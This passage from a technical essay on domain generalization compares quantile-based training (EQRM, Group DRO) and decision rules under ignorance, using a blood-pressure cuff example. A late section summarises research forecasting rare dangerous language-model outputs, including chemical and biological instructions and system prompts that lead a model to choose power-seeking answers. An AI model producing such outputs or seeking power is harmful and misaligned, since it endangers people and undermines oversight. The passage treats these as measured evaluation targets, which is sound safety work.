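### Counting held-out domains

Suppose a developer has finished training a predictor and tests it in m new hospitals, drawn independently from Q. Each hospital has a probability α of having a risk at or below the α-quantile, so all m risks are at or below it with probability α^m. The worst of the m risks therefore exceeds the α-quantile with probability

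1 − α^m.

The table gives, for three test sizes, the probability that at least a fraction α of all hospitals have a risk no higher than the worst one in the test. It also gives the number of tested hospitals at which this probability reaches 90% and 95%.

| Level α | 3 hospitals | 22 hospitals | 100 hospitals | Hospitals for 90% confidence | Hospitals for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
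| 0.90 | 27% | 90% | over 99.9% | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 14% | 68% | 99% | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 20% | 63% | 230 | 299 |

A test in three randomly chosen hospitals has a 73% chance of including none of the worst tenth of hospitals. Testing more patients from the same three hospitals would not change that. The size of the model doesn't matter either, because this calculation concerns only the risks of one trained predictor.

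The highest risk among the tested hospitals is a safe upper limit on the 90% quantile, but often a loose one. The average-tuned predictor has a true 90% quantile of 1.49, while the highest risk among 22 hospitals would typically be about 2.35. With 100 hospitals, a developer can use the sixth-highest risk as the limit with 94% confidence, and it would typically be about 1.87.

These figures assume that the developer fixed the predictor before the test. If the developer compares 1,000 predictors on the same hospitals and wants the limit to hold for every predictor, a simple bound multiplies the failure probability α^m by 1,000. The developer then needs 88 hospitals instead of 22 at the 90% level, and 917 instead of 230 at the 99% level.

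The figures also assume that hospitals are independent. If 100 hospitals belong to 20 purchasing groups and every hospital in a group has the same cuffs, the test contains only 20 independent draws of s², slightly too few for 90% confidence at the 90% level.

### Choosing a predictor and knowing its risk

Choosing a good predictor can take far fewer domains than learning how good it is. For example, a developer who trains with Group DRO on m hospitals tunes the weight on the cuff to the noisiest of them. The table assumes that the noisiest hospital's s² equals the median of the largest of m draws.

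| Training hospitals | Largest s² | Weight b on the cuff | Highest training risk | New hospitals with a higher risk | 90% quantile of risk | 99% quantile of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 21% | 1.36 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 1.38 | 6.7% | 1.30 | 1.93 |
| 22 | 6.5 | 0.24 | 1.53 | 3.1% | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 0.7% | 1.54 | 1.68 |
| 230 | 15.6 | 0.11 | 1.77 | 0.3% | 1.62 | 1.70 |

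Three hospitals are enough to choose a predictor whose 90% quantile is within about 5% of 1.29, the lowest any linear predictor can reach. This is because the quantile changes slowly near its minimum. But the highest training risk, 1.06, is not a reliable limit for new hospitals, since about a fifth of them exceed it. At the 99% level, three hospitals are too few even to choose a good predictor, since the developer's has a quantile of 2.81 and the best possible is 1.67.

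Worst-case training also becomes more conservative as domains are added. A new hospital is noisier than all m training hospitals with probability 1/(m + 1), so Group DRO targets roughly the 90% quantile when trained on nine hospitals and roughly the 99% quantile when trained on 99. Adding hospitals beyond about ten therefore makes the 90% quantile of Group DRO's risk worse. EQRM avoids this because its level α doesn't change with the number of domains.

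The cuff example is easy because it has only one unknown weight, and every sensible value of that weight ranks the hospitals in the same order. A neural network can fit the training hospitals in many ways that lead to very different predictions at other hospitals.

### The bound for EQRM

EQRM picks its predictor by looking at the training risks, so the estimated quantile has to be accurate for every predictor that the algorithm might pick. Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Suppose there are m independently drawn training domains with n cases in each. With high probability, every allowed predictor then satisfies

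|true quantile at level α − ε₂, minus estimated quantile at level α| ≤ ε₁.

The error in the risk, ε₁, goes to zero as the number of cases per domain grows, and the error in the quantile level, ε₂, goes to zero as the number of domains grows. More cases per domain can't reduce ε₂. If ε₂ is 0.05, a developer who trains at α = 0.95 controls the 90% quantile. Earlier bounds for domain generalization limited the average error over test domains or assumed a type of shift, such as covariate shift. This bound limits the proportion of domains with a high risk and assumes nothing about the type of shift.

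The full version of the theorem makes the cost explicit. Apart from a small probability δ that some training risk is badly measured, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most

8·N·exp(−m·ε²/(64L)).

Here ε is the part of the error in the level due to having few domains, and L measures how sensitive the estimate is to the data and is typically 1. N counts the substantially different risk distributions that the method can produce as the predictor varies. Besides allowing extrapolation, smoothing keeps N finite, but it adds a bias that the theorem subtracts from the level.

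This guarantee requires far more domains than are used in ordinary practice. Even if N were 1, its smallest possible value, a failure probability of 10% with ε = 0.1 would take about 28,000 domains. With the 243 training domains of the wildlife-camera dataset that Eastwood and colleagues use, the bound on the failure probability is above 7, so it guarantees nothing. An error of 0.1 is also too large for a cautious developer, because training at α = 0.99 would then control only the 89% quantile. With ε = 0.01, the number of domains rises to 2.8 million.

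The constants come from a general proof and are probably very pessimistic. For a single predictor fixed in advance, the proof's main inequality bounds the error in the quantile level by 0.1 with only 150 domains. The number of domains EQRM needs in a real problem is between 150 and the number the theorem requires, but the theorem does not determine it more precisely.

Eastwood and colleagues accept that the bound is tight only with many domains, though α still controls how conservative the predictor is with few. They tested the blood-pressure model on 1,000 domains of 200,000 cases each. At each quantile they examined, the predictor trained for that level had the lowest risk, as expected from the theory. When they reduced the number of domains, the estimated 90% quantiles became less accurate.

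The other reservation is about the assumption that domains are drawn independently. They suggest training on a random sample, such as 100 US hospitals, but admit that this may be expensive and slow, and that the sample may become unrepresentative as new hospitals open. They suggest that later work could model the dependence between domains, for instance over time. A random sample of 100 hospitals is reasonable for estimating the 90% quantile of a single trained predictor, since the share of hospitals below the estimated quantile has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. For the 99% quantile, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no hospital from the worst 1%.

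### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues ask how many domains a learner has to see. They consider yes-or-no classification with domains drawn independently from a meta-distribution, and set a limit τ on the error, such as 30%. The learner should return a classifier whose error is at most τ in all but a small fraction γ of new domains. Their main assumption is that some classifier in the allowed class has an error comfortably below τ in every domain, and they assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

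The answer depends on how many domains the classifiers' errors can be high or low in independently. For a given limit τ and margin, a set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some classifier has an error above τ in every domain of one group and below τ minus the margin in every domain of the other. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. If it is large, good results in the domains seen so far don't guarantee good results in the others.

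Squared error allows the same definition, and the cuff example has dimension 1. For any weight b above zero, the risk rises with s², so no predictor does well in a noisy hospital and badly in an accurate one. Two hospitals therefore can't be shattered. The example of the two drugs that share a field in the patient record is different. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 3, the hospitals that use the raising drug and those that use the lowering drug are shattered:

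| Weight w on the field | Risk with the raising drug | Risk with the lowering drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 |
| −1 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 66 |

Every combination of low and high risks occurs, so the dimension is 2. A developer who has seen only hospitals with the raising drug learns nothing from them about the lowering drug.

The learner that Dwork and colleagues analyse picks the classifier whose largest estimated error over the m training domains is smallest, the same objective as Group DRO. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the fraction of new domains where its error exceeds τ is at most of order

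(d·log²m + log(1/δ))/m,

where d is the domain shattering dimension. The number of domains therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, and in inverse proportion to the fraction of failures that the developer will tolerate. Each domain must also supply enough cases to estimate the error of every classifier in the class.

They also prove that no learner can do much better. In the proof, every classifier is always right on one very common domain, so seeing it reveals nothing. The remaining probability, 4γ, is spread evenly over d rare domains. Each rare domain exists in two versions, and a classifier that is good for one version is bad for the other. A learner that has not seen a rare domain can only guess its version, so it needs to see about half of them. This takes at least d/(16γ) draws, or more than 60 when d = 10 and γ = 1%. The argument requires adding a few domains to the original family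 and sets a slightly stricter limit on the error, so the lower and upper bounds don't match exactly.

The dimension is never much larger than the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Any class that can be learned from one domain can therefore also be learned across domains. The dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension if the domains resemble one another. If hospitals fall into five kinds, and every acceptable classifier has nearly the same error in all hospitals of one kind, the dimension is at most 5, however complicated the classifiers are. This case is more hopeful for a vendor with a few dozen customers, but someone has to know that there are only five kinds. Dwork and colleagues say that the dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

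This theorem assumes that one classifier does well everywhere, so it is about worst-case learning even though its conclusion allows a fraction of failures. In the cuff example, the smallest risk that any predictor can guarantee in every hospital is 2. The theorem therefore applies only to limits above 2, and the causal predictor already meets those without any training data. A developer wants a lower limit that holds in most hospitals. Three training hospitals, with s² of 0.5, 1 and 2, are enough for a limit of 2 but not for a limit of 1, because the Group DRO predictor trained on them has a risk above 2 in only 3.7% of hospitals but above 1 in 24%.

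### Domains without a common distribution

Domains often can't be sampled at random. A vendor may have data only from the hospitals that agreed to share it, and next year's customers may differ from those hospitals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the meta-distribution and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the test domain. Its motivating example is a diagnostic tool developed at large research hospitals and used in rural clinics.

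No learner can guarantee a low error in this setting, so the goal is relative. Suppose some classifier has an error of at most 10% in every training domain. The benchmark is then the set of all classifiers in the class with an error of at most 20% in every training domain. In the test domain, the learner's classifier should do almost as well as the worst member of the benchmark. The training data give no reason to prefer one member over another, so this is about as much as the data can support.

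In the cuff example, how useful the guarantee is depends on which hospitals are in the training set. Suppose every training hospital has s² = 1 and the limit on the risk is 2. A predictor that repeats the cuff reading has a risk of 1 in training, so it belongs to the benchmark. Its risk is 10.24 in a hospital with s² = 10.24, so the guarantee there is no better than 10.24, however many hospitals with s² = 1 the developer adds. Adding one training hospital with s² = 10.24 removes every predictor with a weight above 0.33 on the cuff, and the largest risk of any benchmark predictor in such a hospital falls to 2. If the developer can choose where to collect data, one hospital with unusually bad equipment is more useful than many typical ones.

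The main theorems concern the number of labelled cases. With k training domains and VC dimension d, the total needed is, up to logarithmic factors and a term for confidence, proportional to

k·d·β/(β − α₀)²,

where β is the limit that defines the benchmark (20% above) and α₀ is the error of the good classifier (10%). In the hardest instances, each training domain is the only one that exposes certain bad classifiers, so the learner must examine every domain thoroughly.

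The requirement drops sharply if the benchmark also admits classifiers that exceed the limit in a fraction γ of the training domains, because the factor k becomes 1/γ. With 1,000 domains, d = 50 and the error limits above, the formulas give about 1,000,000 cases for the strict benchmark and 10,000 for γ = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. One of the two algorithms that achieve this repeatedly picks a domain at random, draws a small batch of cases, and notes which classifiers have a high error on the batch. After many rounds it returns the classifier with the fewest high errors. A classifier that fails in a tenth of the domains is tested on one of them about once in every ten rounds, so the algorithm doesn't have to visit every domain.

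The relaxed benchmark is in effect a quantile constraint, since it admits any classifier that meets the limit in a fraction 1 − γ of the observed domains. Dwork and colleagues (2026) apply it to domains drawn from a meta-distribution and prove that every classifier it admits also meets the limit in most new domains. The fraction of new domains in which a classifier fails can be larger by γ, because it may already fail in that fraction of the observed ones. The relaxation reduces only the number of labelled cases needed. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, so the relaxation doesn't help a developer who has data from too few hospitals.

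A few labelled cases from the new domain don't help in the worst case either. The number of training cases needed stays essentially the same until the sample from the new domain is about large enough to learn from on its own. This holds for the hardest classes of a given VC dimension, but a class with little left to learn is easier. In the blood-pressure model, for example, 20 patients with known true pressure are enough to estimate s² to within about a third, and the developer can use that estimate to set the weight.

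Methods that search for invariance may also need a minimum number of training domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, cite an earlier result that IRM can fail to discard spurious features unless there are more training domains than spurious features. Two hospitals were enough to rule out the cuff reading, but a patient record with 50 unstable fields could require 51. They add that a predictor using only some of the causes can look invariant in all training domains and still fail in a new one if the shift there affects a cause it omits.

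### Training for the tail

Training for the tail might still improve it in practice, regardless of the bounds. Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on two large datasets with many test domains to compare whole risk distributions. They also tested it on ColoredMNIST and the DomainBed image datasets, which have only a few domains each.

#### Wildlife cameras

In the iWildCam dataset, each domain is one camera, and the task is to identify which of 182 species appears in a photograph. There are 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the test risks. CORAL is an older method that aligns the statistics of a network's internal representation across domains.

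| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 6.95 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
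| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

EQRM at α = 0.9 cut the 90% quantile of risk by a third compared with ERM, and EQRM at α = 0.99 cut the worst test camera's risk by about as much. Group DRO also targets the tail, by minimising the largest training risk, but its risk on the worst test camera was slightly higher than ERM's.

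Eastwood and colleagues conclude that training at level α tends to give the lowest risk at the α-quantile. This holds for the two highest levels, but at the median and the 75% quantile, EQRM trained at 0.9 did better than EQRM trained at those levels. EQRM trained at 0.25 had a 25% quantile risk of 0.46, worse than ERM's 0.42, and a median risk more than three times ERM's. The results therefore support training at a high α more than they support matching α to the quantile of interest.

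The test also has few cameras for estimating the far tail. With 48 cameras, the estimated 99% quantile depends only on the two worst, and the worst of 48 random cameras has a 38% chance of lying above the true 99% quantile. Eastwood and colleagues give no error margins for these risks, though they do for their accuracies on the other image data. The difference at the 90% quantile is better evidence than the difference at the maximum, because about five cameras lie above the 90% quantile.

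#### The lower mean

EQRM also had a lower mean risk than ERM on iWildCam, 0.98 against 1.31. This is surprising, because ERM minimises average risk. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or may come from a different distribution than the training cameras, since the test domains in this collection of benchmarks tend to be harder.

The second explanation fits the pattern in the table. Suppose the training hospitals in the cuff example have the usual distribution of s², with a mean of 1.65, but the test hospitals are worse, with a mean of 3.60. The predictor with the lowest average test risk then has a weight of 0.36, which is the weight the developer would get by training at the 90% level. When the test set is harder in this way, training for a high quantile helps at every point of the risk distribution, and EQRM at 0.9 was best or nearly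 best at the median as well as in the tail. But if this is what happened, the test cameras aren't draws from Q, and α = 0.9 no longer means that the limit holds in 90% of new domains. It becomes an allowance for harder conditions, and nobody can calculate its size in advance.

Another possible reason is that pooled ERM favours cameras with many photographs, whereas EQRM counts each camera once. If the reported mean also counts each camera once, EQRM's training objective is closer to it. A large network can also overfit its training data, and a method that keeps reducing the loss on the worst domains may limit this. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but an ERM run that weights cameras equally would test the first.

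#### Groups of molecules

OGB-MolPCBA is a dataset for predicting properties of molecules. It has 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains, which are small groups averaging 3.6 molecules. Over 400 test domains lie above the 99% quantile, more than enough to estimate it. Only ERM and EQRM can be compared, because the published figures for the other methods can't be right. The quantiles for IRM and Group DRO are identical to those for iWildCam, and CORAL's median of 0.32 is too high for its mean of 0.055.

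| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

ERM had the lowest mean risk, as theory would suggest, and EQRM at α = 0.99 more than halved the risk in the worst domain. Risk at the 99% quantile fell much less, from 0.49 to 0.46. The large gain is in one domain out of 43,793, and the domains contain so few molecules that one badly predicted molecule could account for it.

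A rise of 0.002 in the mean is small for each domain, but over 43,793 domains it adds about 90 units of risk, while the risk in the worst domain falls by 9 units. (The total could be anywhere from 45 to 130, because the means are rounded.) A developer who cares about the sum of errors would keep ERM, while one who cannot tolerate a risk of 16 in any domain would accept the higher mean.

The figures are also odd because EQRM at α = 0.99 had a higher mean risk than ERM, although its risk was lower at every quantile that Eastwood and colleagues list above the minimum, including the maximum. The minimum was zero for both. If the mean counts every domain equally, risks must have been higher under EQRM somewhere between the listed levels, most likely among the 400 or so domains between the 99% quantile and the maximum. The average over the worst 1% of domains, which is CVaR at level 0.99, would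 then be higher under EQRM even though the 99% quantile and the maximum were lower. The quantile criterion permits this. If the mean instead counts molecules, it is not comparable with the quantiles.

This dataset has enough domains to make the bound for EQRM somewhat informative, but too few molecules in each to meet the bound's requirements. A risk estimated from three or four molecules is mostly noise. Keeping both errors small requires many domains with many cases in each.

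#### Benchmarks with few domains

ColoredMNIST has two training domains. A red digit has an 80% chance of belonging to the first class in one and a 90% chance in the other. In the test domain the chance is 10%. The shape of the digit indicates the right class 75% of the time in all three domains. ERM reached 27.9% accuracy in the test domain, and Group DRO, starting from an ERM solution, reached 29.0%. With the same starting point, EQRM reached 71.4%, V-REx 71.6% and IRM 69.7%. A model trained on grey digits, and so unable to use colour, reached 72.1%.

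These results provide little evidence about whether anyone can learn a tail from two domains. If the association with colour is 80% in one draw and 90% in another, no reasonable estimate of the distribution would treat 10% as probable. EQRM succeeded because it used values of α extremely close to 1, where it favours equal risks across domains. Eastwood and colleagues note that at α = 0.5 it gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training domains. Starting from ERM also mattered, since no method exceeded about 55% accuracy from a random start.

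The five DomainBed datasets have four or six domains each. Eastwood and colleagues write that this is too few for a meaningful comparison of tails, so they report only accuracies averaged over the choice of test domain. EQRM averaged 64.1% over the five datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM, 64.6% for CORAL, 61.9% for V-REx and 60.9% for Group DRO. It beat ERM on all five, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, though three of the differences are within the error margins. Training for a quantile therefore does not have to reduce average accuracy on these images.

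*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that specialized methods did no better than ERM on average. Eastwood and colleagues reply that averages probably hid the gains. Their iWildCam results support this only in part. IRM beat ERM at the 90% quantile but was much worse on the two worst cameras, and Group DRO was worse than ERM at the median, the 90% quantile and the maximum. The method with a clear gain in the tail, EQRM, also improved the mean.

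Salaudeen and Koyejo also argue that averages over domains can hide poor results in the worst one. But they cite a comparison across a range of real datasets in which ERM's worst-domain accuracy was competitive and often the best. However, worst-domain accuracy on a benchmark with four domains is a weak measure of the tail. Even if the domains were random draws, the worst of four would lie beyond the 90% quantile only 34% of the time, and the worst of six 47% of the time.

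## Matching the criterion to the deployment

Few developers have data from enough domains to measure the tail of the error distribution, so they usually choose a criterion based on facts about the deployment that no training set contains, such as who is harmed by the errors.

### What the developer knows about future domains

Suppose a hospital group picks 100 of its 800 sites at random, collects labelled data there, and installs the software at the other 700. The random sample gives the group a credible distribution Q over sites, so the average and the 90% quantile of the risk are both meaningful.

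A vendor entering a country where every cuff must pass an accuracy test knows only the upper limit that the test sets on s², not how common each value below the limit is. Economists and statisticians call this choice under ignorance, and they worked out the main rules for it around 1950. Abraham Wald's rule is to minimise the largest loss, which is the worst-case criterion. Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret. Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with a fixed weight h on the worst.

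If s² can be anything from 0 to 10, a predictor's best risk is 2(1 − b)² and its worst is 2(1 − b)² + 10b². Hurwicz's score is therefore 2(1 − b)² + 10h·b², which is smallest at b = 2/(2 + 10h). The table also includes a developer who doesn't know s² and so assumes it is uniformly distributed.

| Rule | Weight b on the cuff | Risk at s² = 0 | Risk at s² = 1 | Risk at s² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
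| Wald: smallest worst-case risk | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Hurwicz, h = 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.84 |
| Hurwicz, h = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Savage: smallest worst-case regret | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 2.37 |
| Uniform distribution over s² | 0.29 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.84 |
| Uniform distribution over s | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 2.19 |

The last two rows show the problem with the uniform distribution. A developer who knows nothing about the cuffs has no more reason to spread probability evenly over the variance s² than over the standard deviation s, but the two choices lead to different predictors. Hurwicz's rule gives the same answer either way, because it uses only the two extremes.

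Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, ask which properties a choice rule should have if the decision-maker is completely ignorant. (The paper is much older than its date and grew out of a discussion paper that Hurwicz wrote in 1951.) One natural property is that listing the same possibility twice shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose a developer lists three kinds of cuff, with s² of 0.5, 1 and 2, then learns that the worst kind comes in two colours. Averaging over four kinds instead of three moves b from 0.63 to 0.59, although nothing relevant has changed. The worst case is the same for both lists, so Wald's developer keeps b = 0.5. Quantiles have the same weakness as averages because both depend on how many times each domain is listed.

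According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the papers around Hurwicz's rule characterise all the rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes. A fixed weight h is one of many options, since the weight could also vary with the gap between those outcomes. The theory doesn't determine which h the vendor should use. It establishes only that taking an average means claiming to know some probabilities.

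A charity that sends the software to field clinics may not know any upper limit on s². Hurwicz's rule then selects the causal predictor for any h above zero, as Wald's and Savage's rules do. If a clinic might also use an unfamiliar drug that changes blood pressure directly, the causal predictor's worst case is unlimited too. All the predictors tie under Wald's rule, so the charity would do better to measure a few patients at each clinic first.

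*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* goes further and questions whether Q is ever a suitable description of ignorance. It cites Peter Walley's argument that someone who holds a probability distribution over possible distributions, and acts on it consistently, must act as if there were only one distribution. Assuming a meta-distribution would then amount to assuming that training and test data come from the same source. This is true and harmless for the average criterion, since minimising the average risk is ordinary learning on the mixture of all domains. The argument is less convincing for the quantile criterion. The hospital group's Q describes how many of its sites have bad cuffs, which is a fact about the sites, not a degree of belief. Patients at one site also share the same cuffs, so the mixture doesn't determine the site's risk.

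### Who bears the loss

A vendor with 1,000 hospitals can plan around a risk limit that each hospital has a 90% chance of meeting. About 100 hospitals will exceed it, and if the hospitals are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. The vendor can hire enough support staff for that many.

A single hospital has no other sites to offset a bad result, so one that can't absorb a large loss has reason to choose a higher quantile than the vendor would. It also knows things about itself that the vendor's Q leaves out. Suppose it knows only that its cuffs are better than the median hospital's. The mean of s² among such hospitals is 0.52, so the weight with the lowest average risk is 0.79. For hospitals in the worse half, the mean is 2.77 and the weight is 0.42. The vendor's weight of 0.55 has the lowest average risk over all hospitals, but a hospital that knows which half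 it is in would choose the weight for that half instead.

A health ministry that promises acceptable results at every site has a harder problem. If each of ten independent sites has a 90% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The same arithmetic applies to a single hospital that buys new cuffs every year for ten years. The third column of the table gives the level each site needs for a 95% chance that every site stays within its limit, and the last column gives the weight on the cuff that minimises the risk at that level.

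| Independent sites | Chance that at least one exceeds a 90% limit | Level needed per site | Weight b on the cuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.5% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.95% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 0.04 |

So the ministry moves towards the causal predictor as it adds sites, while a vendor who cares about the total stays at 0.55. With 1,000 sites, the ministry's predictor has a mean risk of 1.85, about twice the vendor's 0.90. Nobody could check a level of 99.995% against data, so in practice a promise about every site amounts to a worst-case criterion with an assumed limit on s².

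Sites that share a supplier fail together. In the extreme case, where all ten always have the same cuffs, the chance of any failure is 10%, compared with 65% for independent sites, but any failure affects all ten at once. The expected number of failing sites is one in both cases. A ministry that can send nurses to one struggling hospital, but not to ten, would prefer independent sites even though it would see failures more often.

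### Scale of deployment

This problem is extreme for language models because they answer so many requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day. If a model gives dangerous instructions on one query in a million, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching it. Over ten million queries, the model would fail ten times on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%.

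The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the average failure rate (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a developer who knew that rate exactly would know the expected total. But a small test can't measure the rate precisely. Zero failures in 1,000 independent queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries. The average also stops being the right measure if a single failure would be a catastrophe. The developer then needs the probability of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues calculate this with the same formula as for the ten hospitals, using a different failure probability for each query.

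The method gets more information from each query by estimating the probability that it elicits the bad behaviour, which can be small but positive even if the model refuses every time in an ordinary test. Extreme value theory suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has about 10⁻³. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, for 10,000 queries and about 18% for 100,000. The method fits this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

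Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. A curve fitted this way estimates the tail poorly because most of the data come from the middle of the distribution.

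A second experiment is closer to domain generalization, because each system prompt resembles a domain. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that businesses use to adapt a language model, for example as a sales or medical assistant. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for instance, to seek more power. They forecast how many prompts would lead the model to choose such answers, using test sets in which none did. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two options may be a poor guide to what it does in an open-ended task.

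All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast can be wrong, and is then usually too low, when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. A vendor whose 100 test hospitals include none with broken cuffs has this problem. The paper proposes training the model so that the tail of its risk is easier to forecast, which changes the predictor rather than the estimate, as the other methods do.

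Later work supports this concern. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a supposedly safe model's harmful outputs are in many cases rare but would still occur at deployment scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that OpenAI's deployment simulations lose resolution once events become rare enough.

### How bad a failure can be

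A quantile criterion ignores the size of failures. This suits a vendor whose contract refunds a hospital's fee whenever the measured risk exceeds 1.5, because the refund is the same for a risk of 2 as for a risk of 20. In the cuff example, a weight of 0.25 leads to the fewest refunds, at 3.7% of hospitals, compared with 9.9% for the average-tuned predictor. The causal predictor has a risk of 2 in every hospital, so the vendor would have to refund all of them.

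If the harm keeps growing with the error, as when software sets the dose of a drug, CVaR or the mean is more suitable. But the developer also has to consider how fast the harm grows, which squared error may not reflect well. Suppose all the noise is normally distributed and a dose does harm only if the predicted pressure is off by more than 30 millimetres of mercury (3 units in the example).

| Hospital | Patients harmed, causal predictor | Patients harmed, average-tuned predictor |
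|---|---|---|
| Median (s² = 1) | 3.4% | 0.04% |
| 90% quantile (s² = 3.60) | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 99% quantile (s² = 10.24) | 3.4% | 11% |
| Mean over all hospitals | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The causal predictor harms about five times as many patients overall as the average-tuned predictor. Its risk is steady at 2 partly because it makes large errors everywhere. A regulator could still reject the average-tuned predictor because of the 11%, particularly if patients at the worst hospitals are also the poorest, but should know that using the causal predictor instead means a higher rate of harm at nearly every other hospital.

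### Noticing a failure

A developer who can notice a failure quickly and withdraw the predictor has less need to hedge against it. Suppose a hospital's cuffs are normal, with s² = 1, for four years and then deteriorate to s² = 30. In each normal month, the average-tuned predictor's risk is 1.29 lower than the causal predictor's. After the change, it is about 7.4 higher. Starting with the average-tuned predictor and switching to the causal one as soon as somebody notices the change gives a lower total risk than using the causal predictor throughout, provided somebody notices within about eight months.

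It could take days to notice that the cuffs have become noisier. The difference between the cuff reading and the salt intake is N_Y + N2, which has variance 2 + s², or 3 when the cuffs are working normally. A program could estimate this variance from each batch of 200 patients and raise an alarm if it exceeds 4. With Gaussian noise, it would raise a false alarm in about one batch in a thousand, and it would almost never miss cuffs noisy enough for the causal predictor to be better.

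Adapting the predictor automatically is riskier than withdrawing it, because the alarm also goes off when the cuffs are fine but the patients have become more varied. A variance of 21 could mean s² = 19 with the usual N_Y, for which the best weight on the cuff is 0.10, or s² = 1 with an N_Y variance of 20, for which it is 0.95. A program that assumed bad cuffs in the second case would have a risk of about 16, when the lowest possible risk is 0.95. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* cites a similar finding that adapting a neural network to unlabelled test data through a side task helps only if the side task's loss is aligned with the main task's.

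For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, which could warn a developer before the first failure. They also expect such monitoring to be less affected by distribution shift, because the data come from the deployment itself, but they didn't test this.

Monitoring doesn't help where the first failure is irreversible or where nobody learns the outcome for years, so both cases call for caution before release. A life insurer, for example, may wait decades to find out whether it priced a policy correctly.

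### When people respond to the predictor

Life insurance applicants want a low price, so they may change whatever the insurer measures. The domain in which the predictor is used then depends on the predictor itself, so Q cannot be estimated from any sample of past domains.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, model this as a two-move game. The leader, here the insurer, commits to a predictor. The follower, here the applicants, sees or queries the predictor and then intervenes on certain features to serve its own aims. The leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know those aims. The follower can't act on the target directly. In their example, a car insurer uses the number of safety features and the car's colour. Adding safety features lowers both the price and the true chance of a claim, but choosing another colour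 lowers only the price.

A cautious leader could use only the causes of the target, since the follower can then change the prediction only by changing those causes. Kühne and colleagues show that this gives up more than necessary. Some effects of the target are out of the follower's reach, and they are safe to use. The stable blanket, a set of features that Pfister and colleagues defined in 2021, contains:

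1. the direct causes of the target;
2. the direct effects of the target, except those the follower can change and anything downstream of them;
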